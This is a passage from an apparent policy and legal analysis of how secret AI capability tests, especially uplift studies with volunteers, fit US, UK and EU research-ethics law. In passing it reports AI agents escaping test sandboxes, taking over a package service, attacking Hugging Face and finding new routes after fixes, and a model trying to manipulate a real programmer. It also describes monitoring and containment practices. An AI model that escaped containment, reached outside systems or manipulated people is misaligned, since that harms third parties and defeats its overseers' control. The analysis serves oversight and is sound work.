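The three disclosures concern agents working alone, so they provide no evidence about volunteers. In the closed facility, the risks to volunteers would come mostly from what they learn and what they may not repeat. A volunteer might learn hazardous information, or find the subject distressing and be unable to discuss it with a doctor or spouse because the study is classified. If related information leaked years later, investigators might suspect former volunteers. Hands-on laboratory studies add the ordinary risk of accidents. Whether volunteers can properly consent to these risks is a matter for research-ethics rules.

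Staff face some of the same risks for longer. An expert red-teamer may spend weeks reading detailed material about mass killing. If they quit, they can't easily describe the job to their next employer.

A plan should contain nearly everything a reviewer needs to judge these risks, including what the scientists tell volunteers, how volunteers can leave, and whom they can talk to afterwards. But it can't show how the model will behave during the test. A model with reduced safeguards may give a hazardous answer to a harmless question, so somebody with the authority to end the session has to watch the screen, and the reviewer can at least insist on that.

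### Other states, and the choice between defence and offence

Suppose a foreign government learns that another country's cleared scientists are secretly measuring how well AI models with their safeguards removed can attack computer networks. The work may be purely defensive, but from outside it would look much like weapons development, and the secrecy would prevent anyone from proving that it was defensive. Biodefence programmes have had this problem for decades, and some have tried reviewing secret projects against treaty obligations.

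If an agent escaped from a secret test, its victim could mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. If the test had belonged to an intelligence agency and the victim had been a foreign ministry, the ministry might have spent those days planning a response. It would have struggled to believe a later explanation that the attack was a classified test gone wrong, and would have had no way to check it.

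A reviewer could reduce this risk by asking for technical blocks on access to foreign government networks, and by asking that officials decide in advance what the government would be willing to reveal after an accident. It is much harder to judge how a rival will interpret scraps of intelligence about a programme. Ethics reviewers have no special insight into that, and a diplomat might be better placed to judge.

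The same result can also serve defence or offence. OpenAI's agents found flaws in the package software that its maker, JFrog, hadn't known about. OpenAI reported them, and the two companies worked together to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs. An agency that breaks into foreign networks could make the same discovery in the same test and keep it for later use. A reviewer could have that choice settled before the test by requiring that the maker learn of any new flaw within a set number of days. This condition would matter more for the NSA, which tests models and also wants to use them, than for a company, and the agency would probably resist it harder.

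### The October 2026 practices

The US government's response to the summer's incidents came on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Following them is voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe ten practices in five stages:

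| Stage | Practices | Examples of what operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organisation | Limit agents to a list of permitted network addresses; assess the risk before starting; hold drills |
| Detect | Monitoring; testing and protecting the monitors | Watch agents' reasoning, outputs and network traffic; plant decoys that reveal an escape; keep agents away from the logs |
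| Respond | Preserving evidence; shutting down unwanted activity | Keep the model and tamper-resistant logs; stop affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | Checking containment before a restart | Show that the new controls would have caught the incident; record the remaining risk |
| Report | Telling affected parties, the government and the public | Notify owners of compromised systems, including those that were not the final target; share near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA |

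The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under these definitions, the takeover of OpenAI's package service on 26 June would count as an incident by itself, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the failed attempt on 8 May would plausibly count as a near-miss. An operator following the practices would have been encouraged to report both to the government.

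As the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA describe them, none of the ten practices requires independent approval before a test. Operators should carry out a structured risk assessment and start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The agencies also want independent auditors and evaluators to assess an operator's controls, monitoring and incident detection. An auditor could therefore report that a sandbox is weak, and senior leadership could still go ahead with the test.

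One risk assessment can also cover many runs. That is sensible for routine work, but in OpenAI's case an assessment from early June would have been badly out of date by the end of the month. The recovery practice is meant to address this by requiring fresh checks before a restart. One suggested check is to replay the incident against the repaired system. OpenAI might well have passed that check on 7 July because it had blocked the routes the agents had used, but the agents then found another. It is probably more useful to follow the agencies' advice and design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

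The word "uninstructed" limits the practices to agents that depart from their instructions, so they don't cover a study that harms its volunteers, an employee who leaks a rubric, or an operator who deliberately points an agent at somebody else's network. It is also unclear how far the agencies follow the practices themselves. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests. The NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use the technology to adopt the practices, but its announcement doesn't mention the agency's own tests.

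MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide after a workshop with more than 400 participants. Some participants warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react. If they are right, more of the protection has to be in place before a test starts, which strengthens the case for having someone check it beforehand.

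### The case against advance review

Testers can object that review takes time they don't have. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the executive order allows the government at most 30 days with a covered model. A two-week committee review would use up all of AISI's time and nearly half of the government's. The delay can also affect people outside the test. Gold reported that when Anthropic's Mythos appeared in the spring, governments, banks and utility companies were worried about what it could do to their systems. A week of committee review would have made them wait another week for an independent answer.

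The volume of testing is a bigger obstacle to review than the schedule. Anthropic's 141,006 runs between April and July come to more than a thousand a day, and nobody could review those one at a time. A reviewer would have to approve whole classes of test, and could miss an important detail, such as a live connection in one partner's environment.

AISI usually writes its plans before the model arrives, which partly answers this objection. A reviewer could settle the questions about internet access, storage and volunteers during that period, but would need to see any later change to those conditions quickly.

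Review also gives more people hazardous knowledge. A spy could bribe or hack a reviewer, or a reviewer could be careless. A standing panel that reviewed several developers' tests would be an especially attractive target, because it would bring together information that AISI deliberately keeps apart. This objection is strongest for biology, where judging whether a proxy task is harmless may require knowledge of the harmful task it stands in for. It is weak for the incidents of 2026, because a reviewer could have asked whether the sandbox was connected to a network without knowing how to attack one.

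Finding reviewers who know enough is another problem. OpenAI's on-call staff had live data and professional training, and in June they still concluded that the run could continue. An outside committee with a written plan would usually have less to work with. It would also have to recruit from the same small pool as the understaffed Commerce centre, and many of the qualified people work for the developers, have worked for them or hope to. A committee without expertise could approve a dangerous test and give everyone involved a false sense of security.

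The most serious objection to review is that blocking a test can also do harm. OpenAI says it switches off its filters because it needs to know a model's underlying abilities to design suitable safeguards, which is a valid reason but not a complete one. A reviewer who insisted on leaving the filters on would make the test safer but could make the result misleadingly reassuring. Reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a test that goes wrong, everyone will know, but if they block a test that would have revealed a dangerous ability, probably nobody will connect the later harm with their decision.

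The weight of this objection depends on the model. The one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A two-week wait might have slowed the company's research, but it wouldn't have exposed the public to an untested product. But if a developer will release a model on Friday whether or not the government has tested it, blocking the test leaves the public with the same model and less knowledge of what it can do. A reviewer would then do better to let the test go ahead without an internet connection than to delay it to argue about whether the connection is necessary.

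## Does research-ethics law cover these tests?

American law requires an institutional review board to approve research on people if a federal agency runs or supports it. This covers uplift studies with volunteers but not normally tests in which a model works alone, so the cyber tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026 would probably not have needed a board's approval even if a federal agency had run them. The law also doesn't apply to a study with volunteers if the agency decides that the study is an operational activity and not research.

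### The Common Rule's four conditions

Many federal departments have adopted the same regulation, the Common Rule. They include Defense (which houses the NSA), Commerce (CAISI), Energy (the nuclear testers) and Homeland Security (CISA). Under the rule, a study needs approval from an institutional review board if it is research, involves a human subject, has a federal connection and isn't exempt.

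The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a consolidated copy from the Department of Health and Human Services, defines research as a "systematic investigation" designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The definition expressly includes testing and evaluation, whatever the agency calls the programme. A test of one model for one decision might not qualify, because officials could argue that they wanted to know only about that model. The benchmarking process in Executive Order 14409 fits the definition better, since its purpose is to compare models over time. Secrecy doesn't affect whether a test qualifies, because a finding can be generalizable even if few people may read it.

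A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Because the information must be about the person, someone who helps to carry out a test isn't a subject unless the investigators are studying them.

The federal condition is met if an agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates the research. A developer that tests its own model with its own money is normally outside the rule, even if its volunteers do the same things a government's volunteers would do. But the Defense Department's instruction on human research, which the Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) reprints with its own additions, defines support to include the use of Defense Department facilities, equipment or staff. A company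 that borrowed a military laboratory for a classified uplift study could therefore come under the Defense Department's rules without receiving any money from it.

Two exemptions might apply to an AI test. One covers research that consists only of educational tests, surveys, interviews or observing public behaviour. The other covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect. The rule's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles. Both also have privacy conditions, and in some cases a board must still do a limited review.

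A study that meets all four conditions goes to a board of at least five people, who can approve it, require changes or refuse it. One member must be concerned mainly with non-scientific matters, and one must have no other connection with the institution. The other members can all be the institution's own employees, so the board may be only slightly independent. Classified research on people has additional rules.

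### The exclusion for national security

The Common Rule also lists activities that do not count as research, including "authorized operational activities (as determined by each agency)" that support intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions. The rule doesn't define "operational". Without this exclusion, someone might argue that an intelligence service needed a review board's approval to interview people about a foreign army, because it would be collecting information systematically.

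Under the words in brackets, the agency itself decides whether the entry applies. Department and agency heads also make the final judgement on whether the Common Rule covers an activity at all. That judgement must be consistent with the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles for research on people, but the rule doesn't require anyone outside the department or agency to agree.

An agency head who accepts that a study is human research but wants to waive some of the requirements must normally publish an advance notice with a justification. The entry on operational activities requires no such notice, so an agency that wants to avoid both review and publicity has a reason to call its study operational.

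Before the exclusion became law, about 60 public comments addressed it, a companion exclusion on criminal justice, or both, and most opposed them, according to the preamble to the revised rule in the Federal Register (2017). Several commenters cited President Clinton's 1997 memorandum, which had stated that classified research was subject to the Common Rule. The departments replied that the exclusion did not contradict the memorandum. They said that operational activities had never been research under the rule and that the exclusion was not meant to narrow the rule's scope.

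If the departments were right, the exclusion removes nothing that would otherwise count as research, and the rule still covers a classified uplift study. That is a good argument to make to an agency's lawyers, but the agency itself decides whether to accept it.

The Defense Department has limited this discretion somewhat. Its instruction defines operational activities as those carried out "solely" to give military forces the information they need to deter war and protect the country. Approval must come from the head of the relevant part of the department, the Defense Secretary, or an agency head with delegated authority. The Air Force goes further, holding that human research is never "solely" for the military mission because it is designed to produce generalizable knowledge. An Air Force unit that used the exclusion for an uplift study would almost certainly contradict the Air Force's own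 instruction.

The Air Force's view doesn't bind the NSA, but the Defense Department's instruction applies to it and lists it among the bodies with programmes for overseeing human research. However, the instruction's wording appears to let the NSA's Director approve an activity as operational, subject to guidance from the department's human-research office. The Director also sets the threshold for covered frontier models.

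The instruction also excludes operational test and evaluation, which roughly means field trials of military equipment under realistic combat conditions. A study of whether a model would help strangers attack a network is not such a trial, but a study of whether it helps the military's own hackers is closer to one, even if the experiment is almost identical.

In 2024 the Air Force added a section on AI to its version. Human research that involves AI tools must now follow the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, and researchers have to describe how they will meet each one. This applies even to studies exempt from the Common Rule's ordinary review. Because the section covers only human research, it adds conditions to an uplift study but doesn't apply to an automated benchmark.

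### Three tests under the rule

| Condition | Automated benchmark | Expert staff probing a model | Uplift study with volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Arguably | Arguably | Almost certainly |
| Is there a human subject? | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Is there a federal connection? | Yes if an agency runs it | Yes if an agency runs it | Yes if an agency runs or supports it |
| Is it exempt? | Doesn't arise | Doesn't usually arise | Possibly, if it is short and harmless |
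| Does it need a board's approval? | No | Usually not | Yes, if it is federal and neither exempt nor excluded |

Suppose CAISSI's software gives a model 5,000 questions and marks the answers. The specialists who wrote the questions are not research subjects, because nobody is studying them. If CAISSI also pays 30 programmers to answer the same questions, to compare the model with skilled people, the programmers probably are research subjects, though an exemption might still apply to their part of the work.

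The law is harder to apply when an agent contacts outsiders. In AISI's test in July, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer. If an American agency had run the test, the programmer would probably not have counted as a human subject, because the Common Rule defines interaction as contact between an investigator and a subject. Here an agent made the contact, and the investigators were studying the agent. The programmer would be more likely to count if the testers went on to analyse the replies. Even then, a review board could not have considered the programmer in advance, because the plan would not have mentioned any such person.

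Expert red-teamers usually fall outside the rule for a similar reason. A staff biologist who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model is recording information about the model, and so is closer to an investigator than to a subject. The work may still be distressing, but any protection has to come from the employer. The answer changes if the agency measures the staff, for instance by timing how long each biologist needs with and without the model.

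The volunteers in the closed facility are plainly subjects, and the study is almost certainly research. The scientists are studying these 80 people only as a sample from which to estimate what novices in general could do, which is a standard way of seeking generalizable knowledge.

A government lawyer might argue that the exemption for benign interventions applies, because the volunteers spend an afternoon writing a plan for an innocuous procedure, which isn't very different from solving a puzzle. But the intervention must be harmless, and a model with reduced safeguards may give the volunteers hazardous information that they then have to keep secret. The exemption also doesn't allow researchers to deceive volunteers about a study's purpose, such as by using a cover story for a classified study, unless the volunteers agree beforehand to be unaware or misled. On these facts, an ethics office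 should send the study to the full board.

### An uplift study that had ethics approval

The clearest real case is a trial in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

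Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but didn't teach participants how to reach them. The virus they tried to make was a type used as a carrier in gene therapy, so it was a proxy for something dangerous.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people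 worse, to 2.62.

This is weak evidence that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. The models also date from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable.

Advarra, a commercial review board, approved the study plan and every amendment to it. One amendment, on the second day, let volunteers move on from a pipetting exercise that was proving too hard. The volunteers gave written consent, could leave without penalty, and completed laboratory safety training before they started. The laboratory met biosafety level 2, the standard for work with moderate hazards.

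The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. An ordinary review board was able to consider this unclassified study of hazardous skills even though some of the models' safeguards had been removed. The government may have good reasons to classify a similar study, but using volunteers and a less restricted model isn't a sufficient reason by itself.

A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the trial's design, considered the ethical risks of publishing, and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. The Forum is an industry group whose members include the companies that made the models. The funders had no authority over the design, but the board was not completely independent of them. If all the money was private,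 the Common Rule probably didn't require the organisers to seek ethics approval.

There was good reason to have a second board, because the Common Rule limits which risks a review board considers. The board must make sure that risks to subjects are as low as a sound design allows, and reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. But it "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying that knowledge. It would therefore examine whether volunteers might hurt themselves in the laboratory, but not whether a published method might one day help someone make a weapon. Institutions must also have procedures for promptly reporting unexpected problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", but these reports come only after the test has started.

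### The rules on hazardous biology

The American rules on dual-use research, which is research that people could use for good or harm, do address those wider risks. In May 2024 the US government issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which combined its oversight of dual-use research with its oversight of work on enhanced pathogens. The policy placed computer models under "Voluntary Guidance", so even it did not require review of them.

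The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). That deadline fell in early September 2025. The replacement appeared nearly 11 months later, on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

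The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work with a biological agent that could make it more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, among other outcomes, and that could seriously damage society. An independent third-party body must review any project that might fall into that category before an agency can fund it. The possible damage includes information hazards, one of the main worries about AI tests in biology.

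The policy does not ban "purely computational" research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from the computer work. A test that only asks a model to design a pathogen, with no plans to make or modify one, would therefore not normally be banned.

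Institutions with federal funding for life sciences must still check all their life sciences research, including bioinformatics, against the policy's definitions. For a chatbot test, this would probably mean a little paperwork at most, because the policy's two categories of dangerous research both require work with a biological agent.

By contrast, a federally funded laboratory uplift study like the trial by Hong and colleagues would need to be checked against the definitions. The carrier virus would probably not raise a problem, but a more realistic substitute might, so a scientifically better study could be more likely to need review.

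The policy tells the White House science office to convene a group of agencies to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, but it gives the group no power to stop a project. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) goes further than the policy's wording, describing a new oversight body that would review how people use and develop AI in biology.

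The third-party body for biology would be a stronger check. It must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. They must include experts in ethics, cybersecurity, biology and national security. Government officials can be members, so the body isn't necessarily independent of the government. It recommends a decision, but the funding agency makes it. A normal review should take no more than 90 days where practicable, and an expedited one for national security no more than 30.

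The Common Rule protects human subjects and the biology policy controls dangerous organisms, so neither covers a test that involves no volunteers and no biological agent. Most automated testing and nearly all cyber testing are of this kind.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no general law equivalent to the Common Rule. Parliament has legislated for particular kinds of research, such as drug trials, and much of the rest depends on the policies of funders and institutions. The Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee reviews research with human participants that the ministry carries out, funds or sponsors. AISI belongs to a different department, so an uplift study it ran alone would not automatically go to that committee. If the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the ministry, recruited the volunteers for a joint study, the study would fall much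 more clearly within the committee's remit.

AISI's own ethics procedure would matter more for most of its work. The institute's 2024 commitment to ethical oversight, like the defence committee's remit, concerned research with human participants, so neither would have required ethics approval for the July cyber test. A British agency can extend its ethics procedure to such tests without a new law, but that also means it can narrow the procedure later.

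The EU's AI Act regulates AI products and their makers, and does not set up ethics committees for research. As adopted in 2024, it excludes AI systems to the extent that someone uses them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion narrower than the American wording. A company that sells a model to the public keeps its duties under the Act for that product, even if an intelligence agency also uses the model in secret.

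A separate provision excludes research, testing and development from the Act before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and for some high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, the Act requires the informed consent of participants in those tests. A laboratory study of whether a chatbot helps novices with hazardous biology would not normally count as a test in real-world conditions. Any duty to get ethics approval would have to come from national law or from the institution running the study.

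## How does ethics review of classified human research work?

Under a 1997 memorandum from President Clinton, US federal agencies should follow a stricter procedure than the Common Rule's before doing classified research on people. The procedure puts an outsider with a security clearance on the review board and lets any member who objects to an approval appeal as far as the White House. This comes fairly close to independent advance review for a secret uplift study, but it does not cover tests in which a model works alone, because the procedure applies only to research on people.

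### The radiation experiments

During the Cold War, the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Energy Department, ran radiation experiments on people, often without their consent. The experiments became a national controversy in the early 1990s, when Eileen Welsome of the Albuquerque Tribune reported on them (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). In January 1994, President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to find out what had happened and propose ways to prevent it from happening again.

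The committee reported in October 1995. It accepted that classified research on people could serve important national security interests, but thought it should be a "rare event". Classified studies already had to comply with the Common Rule, but the committee was worried because the rule allowed exceptions to informed consent and secret studies went through no special review. It recommended that researchers get consent from every subject, tell subjects which agency was sponsoring the work and that the work was classified, and keep permanent records. It also wanted an independent panel of experts and citizen representatives, all from outside government and with security clearances, to approve each project.

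The government's reply, the Human Radiation Interagency Working Group's *Protecting Future Human Subjects*, accepted all of this except the panel. Instead, it promised one nongovernmental member on the ordinary review board and a right of appeal for board members who disagreed with an approval. The reply doesn't explain the substitution, which would give outsiders perhaps one vote in five on the board rather than every vote on the committee's proposed panel.

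### The 1997 memorandum

Clinton signed the memorandum on 27 March 1997, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). Its recipients included the Secretaries of Defense, Commerce and Energy, but not the Department of Homeland Security, which did not exist yet.

The memorandum requires the whole institutional review board to consider a classified study, so the board can't use the Common Rule's expedited process, in which one or a few members can approve a low-risk study. At least one member must come from outside government and hold the right clearance. The ordinary rule only requires a member with no other connection to the institution, who could be an official from a different agency.

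The board then decides whether potential subjects need access to classified information to give valid consent. If they do, the board can force a redesign of the study, because most members of the public can't receive such information.

Researchers may not waive informed consent. They have to tell subjects that the project is classified and what that means. They also have to name the sponsoring agency. The agency's head can withhold the name only if disclosing it could compromise intelligence sources or methods and the research involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. The agency head must consult the Director of Central Intelligence and the President's national security adviser about the danger to sources or methods, and the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) about the risk to subjects.

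If the board approves the study, the agency head must also personally approve it. Each September, agencies tell OSTP how many classified human studies they have under way, how many they finished in the past year, and how many subjects each one has. OSTP reports the totals to the President and congressional committees, and publishes them.

The memorandum's introduction also says that it requires permanent records, but none of its numbered provisions includes that requirement. An agency that wanted to keep records for only ten years could have cited that omission.

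### The dissenting member's appeal

Under the Common Rule, a majority of the members present can approve a study, and an outvoted member has no formal appeal. Under the memorandum, any member who thinks a classified project should not go ahead can appeal to the head of the sponsoring agency. If the agency head upholds the approval, the member can appeal again to the Director of OSTP. The Director can approve or reject the project, or convene a new board of cleared people from outside government to decide. The memorandum therefore includes the committee's independent panel only as an option in the second appeal.

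Only a board's decision to approve a study can be appealed. Officials can stop a study that a board has approved, but they can't approve one it has refused. These rules favour caution, which makes sense for research whose subjects can't complain in public.

Only board members have this right, so a volunteer or a worried scientist would have to persuade a member to object. The appeal provisions include no deadline and no rule on whether a study must wait while an appeal is pending.

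The Director of OSTP is independent of the sponsoring agency but not of the President. The Director may be even less independent on AI tests, because Executive Order 14409 makes the President's science and technology assistant an adviser on the NSA's classified benchmarking, and the same person usually holds both posts. A member who objected to a study connected with that programme could therefore have to appeal to someone who had helped design it.

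### The rules in force

The memorandum told agencies to write most of these protections into the Common Rule within a year. The version of the rule in force since 2018 still lacks them, including the requirements for a cleared nongovernmental member and an appeal for dissenters. The departments almost certainly knew about the memorandum when they revised the rule, because public commenters cited it.

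From March 1998, the memorandum forbade any agency to conduct or support classified human research unless the agency had issued the Common Rule with the memorandum's changes. Taken literally, this bars every agency whose rule lacks those changes. The Energy Department has continued such research under internal directives. *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016), a notice from the department, records that its lawyers had found the memorandum to be in effect and applicable to the department.

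The department could reasonably argue that a directive with the same protections achieves the memorandum's purpose. But a department must ask for public comments when it changes a regulation, and it can usually change a directive without doing so. A court is unlikely to settle the matter, because the memorandum gives nobody enforceable rights against the government.

A 2019 order cancelled the 2016 notice, according to White's *DOE O 443.1C, Protection of Human Research Subjects*. The current version, the Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2026), replaced the 2019 order on 5 August 2026. Contractors run most of the department's laboratories, and requirements already in a contract stay in effect until someone amends the contract. Two laboratories could therefore be following different versions this year.

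The Defense Department's rules are in Instruction 3216.02, which covers classified research in section 3.13. The catalogue publisher GlobalSpec lists versions from April 2020 and June 2022, and the June 2022 version is the newest. People who apply the rules don't always use the newest version. The University of Nevada, Reno updated its manual, *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research*, on 31 August 2026, but the manual still contains the 2011 rules on classified research. It also cites the 2011 edition for its definition of minimal risk, though it cites the newer edition for research on military staff. The Defense column below follows the manual, and the current section 3.13 prevails wherever the two differ.

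| | 1997 memorandum | Energy Department, 2026 order | Defense Department, as the University of Nevada, Reno recites its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of consent | Never | Only for a study that fits a Common Rule exemption | Never |
| Withholding the sponsor's name | Only at minimal risk, to protect intelligence sources or methods | Same conditions; the board must also find that this won't adversely affect subjects | Allowed at minimal risk; above that, only with the Secretary's permission |
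| Who must meet | Full board | Full board, with the outside member present | Full board |
| Outside member | Nongovernmental and cleared | Cleared; not currently a federal employee or an employee of a department site contractor | Not a federal employee |
| Final approval | Agency head in person | A senior official, who may brief the Secretary first | Defense Secretary |
| Appeal against an approval | Agency head, then the Director of OSTP | The same senior official, then the Energy Secretary, then the Director of OSTP or the Director of National Intelligence | Defense Secretary |

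The Energy Department's rules have loosened in some ways. In 2016 a board needed at least five voting members present, including a non-scientist and the outside member. The 2026 order requires the outside member but doesn't repeat the minimum of five. The Common Rule's ordinary quorum is a majority of the board, so three members of a five-person board could meet and two of them could approve a classified study.

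The 2016 notice also ruled out any waiver of consent. Under the 2026 order, a board can waive consent for a study that fits an exemption, such as the one for brief and harmless behavioural interventions, but the full board must still review the study. Allowing this waiver seems to contradict the memorandum. The department could reply that the memorandum left the exemptions open, since it told agencies to ask the public whether they should still apply to classified research.

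Neither department's definition of an outsider is very demanding. An official who retired last month qualifies under both, and an employee of a Pentagon contractor qualifies under the Defense definition. A cleared employee of an AI developer could qualify under either, although the Common Rule separately bars board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

The senior official in the table is the Energy Department's institutional official, who oversees its human research from the Office of Science. This official appoints the members of the department's central boards, gives final approval to classified studies and hears the first appeal. Someone who has lost a vote therefore appeals first to the person who chose the board and who must also decide whether to approve the study. The second appeal goes to the Energy Secretary, who is further from the project.

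At the last level, the 2026 order adds the Director of National Intelligence as an alternative to the Director of OSTP and lets either pass the appeal to a designee. The wording suggests that the dissenting member chooses between the two directors. The choice has become less attractive for AI because the current Director of National Intelligence also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. If either director convenes a new board, its members need only be unaffiliated "to the extent possible", whereas the memorandum required all of them to come from outside government.

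The Defense Department's appeal process, as the manual describes it, ends with the Secretary, who must also approve the study. A dissenter at the NSA might cite the memorandum and try to appeal to OSTP, but couldn't rely on the department's procedure to do so.

### How often agencies use it

The best public evidence comes from the Energy Department, which released a list of its classified human studies in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. The studies have names such as Tristan, Idaho Bailiff and Moose Drool, and the Federation of American Scientists found little public information about what they involved. The Washington Free Beacon's *Feds Continue Classified Experiments on Humans* counted at least 12 programmes on the list, with about 300 participants in total. The Black Vault's *From Blue Dragon to Woodstock* describes a later release covering the following fiscal year, and reports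 ten projects for 2017 and eleven open ones for 2018.

The two counts for 2017 don't match, perhaps because one includes projects that the other treats as closed. On either count, classified human research at the department was uncommon, but somewhat less rare than the committee had in mind. Programmes averaged about 25 participants, so the hypothetical uplift study, with 80 volunteers, would be a large one.

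These figures are at least eight years old. No later count or comparable Defense Department figures appear to be public. People outside government had to request one department's list, which the memorandum's annual totals should have made unnecessary, and The Black Vault waited seven years for its copy.

There is no public record of a review board refusing a classified study, or of a member appealing an approval. Perhaps boards do refuse studies, but the refusals are secret. Researchers may also change a doubtful plan before the vote because they know a member could appeal to the Secretary, so the right to appeal could have an effect even if nobody uses it. Or board members may simply approve every study they review. Even a yearly count of refusals and appeals, without project names, would help distinguish these possibilities.

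### The uplift study before a board

Suppose the Energy Department runs the invented biology study, with its 80 volunteers, at one of its laboratories.

First, someone has to recognise the study as research on people. The 2026 order makes senior officials responsible for having all proposed research, tests and data collection checked for human involvement. A review board or a human-subjects office then decides whether the project counts as human research, so the scientists can't decide this alone by calling their study a software test.

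Intelligence-related studies go to the Central DOE IRB-Classified. The department set up this board in 2012, and it also serves sites that have no classified board of their own, according to *Human Subjects Research*, a page from ORISE, an institute that supports the department. Two managers of the department's human-subjects programme co-chair the board. The department's intelligence office supplies the vice chair and the administrator. These appointments help the board understand secret work, but they also let the people who commission intelligence studies help run the board that reviews them.

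The board reads the consent form, which has to state that the study is classified, what that means and which part it applies to. For example, volunteers might be allowed to tell a friend that they compared a chatbot with a search engine, but not to reveal the chatbot's answers. If an intelligence agency is paying for the study and wants to stay anonymous, the board has to decide whether the study poses more than minimal risk, because the scientists would then have to name the agency. The board could reasonably find that it does, since a volunteer may come away with hazardous information and have to keep it secret for years, which few people have to do in daily life.

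The hardest question for this study is whether the volunteers need classified information. They know they are planning a harmless procedure, but they may not know that it stands in for a step towards a weapon, and that connection may be classified. Someone willing to help test a chatbot might object to helping the government estimate how easily a beginner could cause an epidemic.

The scientists could recruit only people with clearances and tell them everything, but that would weaken the experiment, because cleared employees of a nuclear laboratory are not typical beginners. It would also make consent more doubtful. The 2026 order treats the department's employees as potentially vulnerable subjects, and scientists who target them need extra approval. Under the Defense rules, according to the University of Nevada, Reno, supervisors must stay away from recruitment sessions, and the consent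 form must mention any risk that a participant could lose a clearance.

A better solution would be to tell participants, in an unclassified sentence on the consent form, that the study measures whether AI could help an untrained person do serious harm with biology. This would reveal very little, since governments already say publicly that they test for this. If officials refused to allow even that, the board should reject the study.

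Suppose seven members attend and five vote to approve. The outside member votes against, because a distressed volunteer would have nobody to talk to afterwards. The member appeals to the institutional official, and if necessary to the Secretary and then to OSTP or the Director of National Intelligence. The simplest remedy would be a cleared counsellor, and the institutional official would probably agree to provide one rather than explain the disagreement to the Secretary. The procedure works well for objections like this, which are specific and easy to fix.

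The process is less suited to a deadline, since an appeal has three levels and no time limits and could take months. The scientists would be wise to bring the study to the board before the model arrives.

The procedure would also give the volunteers some protection after the study, because a volunteer who later disputes what the scientists promised could ask for a copy of their signed consent form. The department must keep the review records permanently and store copies of the signed classified consent forms away from the researchers' office. Researchers must tell the volunteers how to get a copy of their own form.

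The radiation committee recommended that the government consider a scheme to compensate people injured by federal research. The government declined to propose one and pointed to the existing system of liability and insurance. A volunteer harmed in a classified study would therefore probably have to sue for compensation.

### Outsiders, leaks and the use of results

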